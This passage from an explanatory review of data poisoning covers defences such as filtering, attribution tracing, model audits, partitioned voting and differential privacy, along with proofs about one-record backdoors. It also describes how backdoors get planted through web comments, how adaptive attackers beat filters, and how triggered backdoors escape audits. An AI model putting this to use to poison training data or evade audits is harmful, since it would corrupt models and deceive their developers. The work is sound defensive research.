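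A developer can also look for repetition instead of judging each document's content. However, Graf and colleagues found that a filter for duplicate documents made no difference to how many planted comments survived. This is unsurprising if the comments appear on different pages, because the filter compares whole documents.

Counting repeated phrases can be more effective. One of TraceGuard's six measurements does this. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified all the poison in one attack and 58% in another. But ordinary phrases recur thousands of times in web text, so a phrase that occurs 250 times would not look unusual there.

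Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the poison meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions. But about two-thirds of the claims meant to influence a model's opinions remained, presumably because a faithful rewrite preserves the meaning of a fluent claim.

Provenance records, which show where each document came from, would let a developer limit the contribution of each source. If an attack needs more than 100 documents and the developer accepts at most ten from each source, the attacker needs at least 11 sources. A similar limit worked well in federated learning. On the web, it's harder to decide what counts as one source. An attacker who posts comments can spread them over thousands of other people's websites, so a limit per website would do little to stop the attack. A limit per author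 would be stricter, but the attacker could use many accounts.

The developer could instead exclude a type of content, such as comment sections. Few pages have comments, so removing them might not lose much text. Graf and colleagues found that poisoning through advertisements, which also let outsiders place text on other people's pages, does not work because the text that crawlers extract does not include the advertisements' content.

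### Tracing behaviour back to its records

After a model produces an unwanted output, the developer can estimate which training records caused it. A simple method compares gradients to calculate how training on a record would change the parameters, and how that change would affect the probability of the output. The most likely causes are the records that would raise that probability most.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, a 2025 paper, tested representation gradient tracing, which traces gradients through the model's internal representations, on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, of which 250 (5%) were poisoned. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the method ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones with nearly 100% precision. Older gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned and clean examples were very similar.

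The records that a training data attribution method identifies depend on what the investigator asks it to explain. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests this with a backdoor whose trigger works only in certain contexts. The training data also contain harmless examples with the same trigger and correct answers, which a good method should not identify as causes of the backdoor. The paper argues that the definition of the behaviour is critical to finding the right records. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that a single type of method may give an incomplete explanation, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim.

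Tracing therefore complements filtering but can't replace it. Tracing requires an example of the bad behaviour, and getting one for a backdoor usually means finding the trigger first. It also has to pick the poison out of far more records in a pretraining dataset than in a fine-tuning set of 5,000.

### Auditing the finished model

Auditing means looking for bad behaviour in the model itself. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models trained on their poisoned data. The first used Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversations. In the second, they started the model's answer with a suggestive phrase, such as a statement about its loyalty, and let the model continue. In the third, they asked the model direct questions, for example about its favourite things.

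Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. Direct questions did much better when the preference was always active. The judge reported a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. Suggestive openings gave mixed results. Both methods did much worse when the preference needed a trigger. Direct questions therefore succeeded where most of the data filters failed, but only on the attack without a backdoor.

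A developer can also defend the model while people use it, without identifying any poisoned records. Zhao and colleagues tested CleanGen, which intervenes as the model writes its answer. It reduced the success rate of each of the 16 attacks to 0.3% or less, but it often made the model perform much worse. On one question-answering dataset, accuracy fell from 62–64% to 11–34%.

### Whether the defender's second move helps

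Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers must choose their poisoned records before defenders inspect the data and the trained model. A developer can run a filter invented next year on a dataset collected today, while the attacker can no longer change the records in it.

The tracing results support this argument when someone has already noticed the behaviour. The poisoned records are still in the dataset, and the investigator has a prompt to search with. Removing the behaviour may be harder than finding its cause. Graf and colleagues point out that a developer might have to repeat pretraining from scratch.

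Acting after the attacker helps the developer much less before anyone has noticed a problem, because the developer doesn't know what was planted or whether there was an attack at all. Phantom Transfer also shows that knowing about the attack may not be enough to stop it, although the attacker's huge budget makes it an extreme case.

Moving first is also less of a disadvantage if the attacker can predict the defence. Li and colleagues tested attackers who knew exactly how TraceGuard worked. In one attack, adapting the images and text reduced the filter's recall to 1%, but it also reduced the attack's success rate without any filter from 87% to 8%. In another, changing the wording reduced recall to 13%, and the attack then succeeded 16% of the time after filtering, compared with under 2% before the changes. Evading a filter can therefore make an attack much weaker, but does not always make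 it useless. A developer can make such preparation harder by keeping a filter secret. The filters for Dolma 3 are public, and Graf and colleagues assume that an attacker would run them on the poison before posting it.

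## What has been proved about attacks and defences

Researchers have proved results about how little poisoned data an attacker needs and how much a defence can withstand. Unlike an experiment, a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, but those assumptions usually describe much simpler models than the ones developers now train.

### A backdoor from one record

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned record can plant a backdoor. Earlier proofs of this kind assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. Here the attacker has seen none of the clean records and knows only their number n, an upper limit R on their length, the range of the model's outputs and the training method. Each record is a list of numbers, and its length is the square root of the sum of their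 squares.

The simplest case is a support vector machine, the kind of classifier that Steinhardt and colleagues used. Training minimises

½‖f‖² + C × (sum of the losses on all records)

where f is the list of weights and C sets how much the data count against the penalty. The attacker picks a direction at random and adds one record of length r in that direction, with the label they want. To trigger the backdoor, they add a multiple of this record to an input.

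In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any given record. Suppose its cosine with every clean record is at most τ. Each clean record can then push the classifier along that direction with a strength of at most CτR, so all of them together push with at most CnτR. The poisoned record pushes with strength Cr until the classifier fits it. Adding the penalty and working out where the forces balance gives the condition

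r(r − nτR) > 1/C

If r satisfies it, training has to fit the poisoned record, and a large enough trigger changes the classification of every input.

The number of clean records still matters in this condition, because r must grow roughly in proportion to n. The attacker compensates for more clean data by using a longer record instead of more records. The same is true in ridge regression, where training fits one record with a feature value of 10 as closely as 100 records with a value of 1. A budget of one record therefore does little to limit the attacker's influence if the record can be arbitrarily long.

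For 1,000 images from MNIST, which have 784 pixels each, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.036 with an image. There is about a 94% chance that none of the 1,000 cosines exceeds 0.143. With τ = 0.143, the proof requires a poisoned record about 143 times as long as the longest clean image. This assumes the worst case, in which every clean image pushes against the poison. If their pushes had random signs, they would add up to only about 1.1R, and a record of roughly normal length might be enough.

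If the clean data do not use the chosen direction at all, τ is zero and the condition becomes r > 1/√C, whatever the size of the dataset. The corner pixel in *BadNets* was such a direction because it was dark in every clean image. Peinemann and colleagues proved that the poisoned linear model then makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as a clean model. Its weights split into two perpendicular parts, one fitted to the clean records and one to the poisoned record, and clean inputs have no component along the second. To check this, they added a feature to their datasets that was zero in every clean record. The poisoned and clean models' predictions for 100 test records agreed to two decimal places.

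Manoj and Blum had also proved that a fixed number of records is enough when the clean data leave a direction unused. For linear classifiers, the number their guarantee requires is on the order of the number of features divided by the tolerated failure rate. With 784 pixels and a 1% failure rate, that is on the order of 78,000 records. An attacker who can choose the record's length needs only one record.

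### What the proof covers in neural networks

The proof extends to ReLU networks, whose layers replace negative values with zero, if the layers have no bias terms (constants added to their outputs). Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number α multiplies its output by α as well. If p is the poisoned record and x an ordinary input, then

f(x + αp) = α × f(p + x/α)

For a large α, the term x/α is tiny, so the network gives the marked input the same label as the poisoned record.

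The harder step is to prove that training fits the poisoned record at all. Peinemann and colleagues tracked the lengths of records and the angles between them from layer to layer. Their proof assumes very wide layers, weights that stay close to their random starting values, and an attacker who knows how quickly the network's output can change near the poisoned record. Language models do not meet these conditions. Their training records are also made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker cannot make one a hundred times as long in the sense the proof requires. The theorem therefore does not explain why 250 documents were enough in pretraining.

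In experiments on seven datasets, classifiers backdoored with one poisoned record among 1,000 to about 50,000 clean ones gave the attacker's label to every test input carrying the trigger. Performance on clean inputs fell modestly or not at all. On three of the datasets, including CIFAR-10 and the spam collection Spambase, the poisoned record was no longer than the longest clean one. The trigger was within that length only on Spambase. On CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image, and adding it would probably produce pixel values outside the range an ordinary image file can store.

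The study does not examine whether a filter would catch the poisoned record. A record 143 times as long as any other would be easy to find. One of normal length might pass a distance test, though an image made of random pixel values would still look odd to a person.

### General quality and the poisoning rate

Clean records push hard on the parameters that determine a model's general quality, so a single record does little there. Halder and colleagues measured the damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text:

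Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model) / (perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The experiments used models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The poison imitated chats in which a trigger preceded gibberish or a French translation. It might also have planted a backdoor, but the paper reports only the effect on clean text. Δ was roughly proportional to εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and a is the non-integer exponent.

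A model with one parameter θ shows why smooth models lead to an exponent of 2. Suppose the clean loss is hθ²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and curvature h, and the poison adds a constant slope g. Training then minimises approximately

hθ²/2 + εgθ

so θ settles at −εg/h, and the clean loss rises by ε²g²/(2h). Because the clean loss is flat at its minimum, moving θ a small distance raises it only by the square of that distance. The formula also shows that flat directions are vulnerable. If the curvature is a hundredth as large, the same poison does a hundred times the damage.

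The trained models did not follow this rule. The exponent was near 1 early in training, then fell towards 0 in the smaller models and rose in the larger ones. At the training length that Halder and colleagues set for each model size, larger models had a higher exponent.

They explain such exponents by heavy-tailed data, in which rare records have extreme values. In their solvable model, the chance that a clean value exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one value in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in ten thousand exceeds 100. A learner can protect itself by cutting off each record's influence at a limit τ. A low limit discards useful information from the extreme clean records, and a high one lets each poisoned record push harder. With many records per feature, the resulting error in the parameters is about

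Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ

where A and B are constants. The best limit makes the two terms similar in size, so τ is proportional to ε^(−1/q) and the error to ε^(1−1/q). The loss depends on the square of the error, which gives an exponent of 2 − 2/q.

With few records per feature, most features receive no poison, but a feature that does receive a poisoned record has little clean data to outweigh it. The squared error is then of order τ² on a share of the features proportional to ε. The damage from the poison is therefore of order ετ² instead of (ετ)², and the best limit gives an exponent of q/(q + 2). The last column of the table shows how much damage remains after a defender cuts the poisoning rate to a tenth.

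| Data | Exponent | Damage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth model | 2 | 1% |
| q = 4, many records per feature | 1.5 | 3% |
| q = 2, many records per feature | 1 | 10% |
| q = 4, few records per feature | 0.67 | 22% |
| q = 2, few records per feature | 0.5 | 32% |

Simulations of this model matched both formulas. Removing most of the poison therefore helps much less when the data are heavy-tailed, especially when clean records are scarce.

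The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as the cut-off, because models learn steep directions quickly and flat ones slowly. In a model with 168 million parameters, they found signs that very flat directions are common enough to form a heavy tail. Putting their measured tail exponent of about 0.33 into the simplest version of their formula gives a = 1.14. Cutting the poisoning rate to a tenth would then leave about 7% of the damage.

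However, at any fixed point in training, the paper's formula is the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term proportional to ε². If both terms are positive, the exponent of that sum lies between 1 and 2. A different exponent can appear only if training time changes with the poisoning rate, but the experiments compared models at matched times. The formula therefore doesn't explain why the exponent fell towards 0 in the smaller models. The paper acknowledges that its account of language models rests on hypotheses it has not established.

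Whatever the exact exponent, general damage and backdoors depend very differently on the amount of poison. With an exponent of 1.14, the 250 documents in the largest gibberish experiment would do less than a thousandth of the general damage that 0.1% poison does, yet they reliably planted a backdoor. This is only an illustration, since the power law may not hold at such low rates.

### Voting by models trained on separate data

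Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not need to identify any poisoned record:

1. Calculate a fixed number, called a hash, from each training record and use it to assign the record to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Have all k models classify an input, and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash depends only on the record itself, so adding or removing a record changes one part of the data and at most one vote. For images, the hash was the sum of the pixel values.

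Suppose that 250 models classify an image, and 180 vote for "dog", 40 for "cat" and 30 for other classes. Each poisoned record can at most turn one "dog" vote into a "cat" vote, which reduces the lead of 140 by two. After 70 such changes, the vote is tied at 110. The answer is therefore certain to remain "dog" after 70 added records if ties go to "dog", and after 69 if they go to "cat". Altering an existing record counts as removing one and adding another, so the guarantee covers half as many alterations.

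This certificate holds for any poison, even if the attacker knows the hash and places each record in the part where it does the most harm. Ten perfectly consistent records still change at most ten votes, and a very long record can ruin only one model.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. With 250 models, each gets only about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results, with total training times calculated from their figures for a single graphics processor. The certified number is the number of additions or removals at which half the test images are still guaranteed a correct answer. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

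| Dataset | Models | Certified number | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model | Total training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 6.6 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 13.5 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 2.4 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.5% | 23.2% | 5.0 hours |
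| GTSRB | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 2.2 hours |
| GTSRB | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 2.7 hours |

With k models, the highest possible certificate is k/2, so adding models raises that limit, but each model becomes less accurate and the models agree less often. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of models from 50 to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the certificate. The best certificate on CIFAR-10, nine images, is far below the 50 to 500 poisoned images used in most of the targeted attacks on that dataset. The vote's accuracy of 70% is well below the 92 to 93% that networks reached in the spectral filter experiments.

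The method does much better if the attacker can change labels but not images. All the models can then share features learned from the full set of unlabelled images, and only the labels are divided among them. With 1,000 such models on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.0%, and the predictions for half the test images withstood 392 changed labels. A specialised version for distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 had an accuracy of 95.5%, and every correct prediction withstood 5,952 changes among 13,007 labels. These guarantees do not cover attacks that add or alter images.

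The basic certificate also covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this requires the trigger to have no effect without poisoned training data. If the lead for an image with the trigger is large enough, the models are then guaranteed to give the same answer as they would have after clean training. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each record in several models, which improves the certificates.

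This kind of protection would be expensive for a language model. To withstand 250 added documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, and all of them would have to agree. If the developer divided the 260 billion tokens from the largest gibberish experiment among them, each model would train on about 520 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full dataset is enough for one with 13 billion. The developer could train larger models on the same small parts, but would then have to run 501 large models for every answer.

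### A limit for every defence

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture a limit on how much poisoning any defence can tolerate. The limit depends on n, the smallest number of clean records from which some learner can reliably classify a given test input. In a dataset of N records, they conjecture, an attacker who changes on the order of N/n of them can reduce any learner to guessing on that input. If the input needs 200 clean records and the dataset has 50,000, that is on the order of 250 changed records. The conjecture assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can both add and remove records.

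Intuitively, if N/n of the N training records are poisoned, a random sample of n records contains one poisoned record on average, so a learner can hardly get enough clean data to learn the task.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for several artificial tasks. In one, the records form k clusters that are easy to tell apart, and the learner needs on the order of k clean records to match each cluster to its name. If two of the clusters are cats and dogs, an attacker who swaps the labels on half of each leaves the learner no way to tell which name belongs to which cluster. When the N training records are divided equally among the classes, this attack changes N/k labels. In another task, m different inputs have unrelated labels, so the learner must have seen the input it is asked about. That takes on the order of m records, and the attacker only has to change the N/m copies of one input.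 They also proved the conjecture for classes whose records follow bell curves with the same spread in every direction.

A more general argument involves two possible sources of data that call for different answers. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ records to tell the sources apart, and an attacker can make one look exactly like the other by changing, on average, δN of the N training records. If the number of records the learner needs, n, is only about 1/δ, the attacker changes about N/n records on average.

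But the conjecture seems too pessimistic when a learner needs many more than 1/δ records. Suppose that 51% of the records of one input carry the correct label and 49% carry a wrong one. A majority count needs about 4,100 records to find the correct label with 90% reliability. With a million records, N/n is therefore about 240, but the correct label leads by 20,000, so the attacker has to change about 10,000 labels to remove the lead. The ratio between these two numbers grows as the labels become noisier. In the two tasks with clusters and unrelated inputs, by contrast, the clean labels contain no noise.

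If the conjecture is right for a task, voting by separate models is nearly the best possible defence. If each model gets n records, there are N/n models, and the vote's certificate can approach half that number. A method that learns from fewer records therefore makes the vote more robust. Wang and colleagues doubled the certificates on CIFAR-10 and tripled them on GTSRB, without losing accuracy, by changing only how they varied the training images.

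### A constant count or a constant share

For a fixed task, n does not change as data accumulate, so N/n grows in proportion to the dataset. The best defence would then tolerate a constant share of poison, and an attack using a fixed number of poisoned records would eventually fail. The voting method shows, without relying on the conjecture, that this is possible. With 200 records per model, ten times as much data gives ten times as many models of the same average accuracy. The winning answer's typical lead grows about tenfold, and so does the number of poisoned records the vote can withstand.

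The near-constant count found in pretraining is therefore a property of the usual way of training, in which one model learns from all the data, rather than of learning in general. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that defenders can withstand poison if its share shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows.

However, if clean training already gives the attacker's desired result with noticeable probability, another cited proof shows that an attack needs to replace only on the order of √N of the N training records, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 in a million. This fits the finding that some photographs are much easier targets than others.

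The task may also change with the dataset. Developers train on more text partly so that their models can learn rarer facts and harder skills. If a skill takes a fixed share of the whole dataset to learn, n grows along with N, and N/n stays constant. Voting also makes rare facts harder to learn. If only ten documents mention a fact, at most ten of the 501 models can learn it from them, and the others will outvote those ten. A model that can learn from a few documents therefore cannot be made to ignore every small set of poisoned ones.

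### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits the influence of every record by adding randomness to training. Its purpose is to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's record was in the data. If the datasets D and D′ differ in one record, the training method must satisfy

P(outcome after training on D′) ≤ e^κ × P(outcome after training on D)

for every possible outcome. The number κ, usually written ε, is the privacy parameter, and a smaller κ means stronger protection.

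In 2019, Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this property to limit data poisoning. The attacker can turn a clean dataset into a poisoned one by changing one record at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of the attacker's preferred outcome by at most e^κ, so k changes multiply it by at most e^(kκ). The limit therefore weakens exponentially with the number of poisoned records. Suppose that κ is 0.1 and that clean training gives the attacker's outcome 0.1% of the time:

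| Poisoned records | Highest possible probability of the attacker's outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.27% |
| 30 | 2.0% |
| 50 | 15% |
| 70 | no limit |

The guarantee holds up to ln(1000)/κ records, or about 69. With κ = 1, the limit would be about seven. An attack with more records may still fail, because the limit is based on the worst case, in which every record has the greatest influence the definition allows.

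The number of records protected can still grow with the dataset. Suppose a program publishes the mean of N values between 0 and 1, plus random noise with a typical size of 0.01. Replacing one record moves the mean by at most 1/N, and with a suitable kind of noise, κ is 100/N. For 10,000 records, κ is 0.01 and the guarantee runs out after about 690 changes. For a million records, it runs out after about 69,000. Both limits are about 6.9% of the dataset, so with the same noise, the protection again depends on the share of poisoned records.

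Differential privacy covers any behaviour of the trained model, including a backdoor in the text it writes, whereas the vote of separate models covers only classification. κ would have to be about 0.009 per document to ensure that 250 poisoned documents make a planted behaviour at most ten times as likely. Training a neural network with strong privacy usually requires a lot of noise, which can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did in the *Witches' Brew* experiments.
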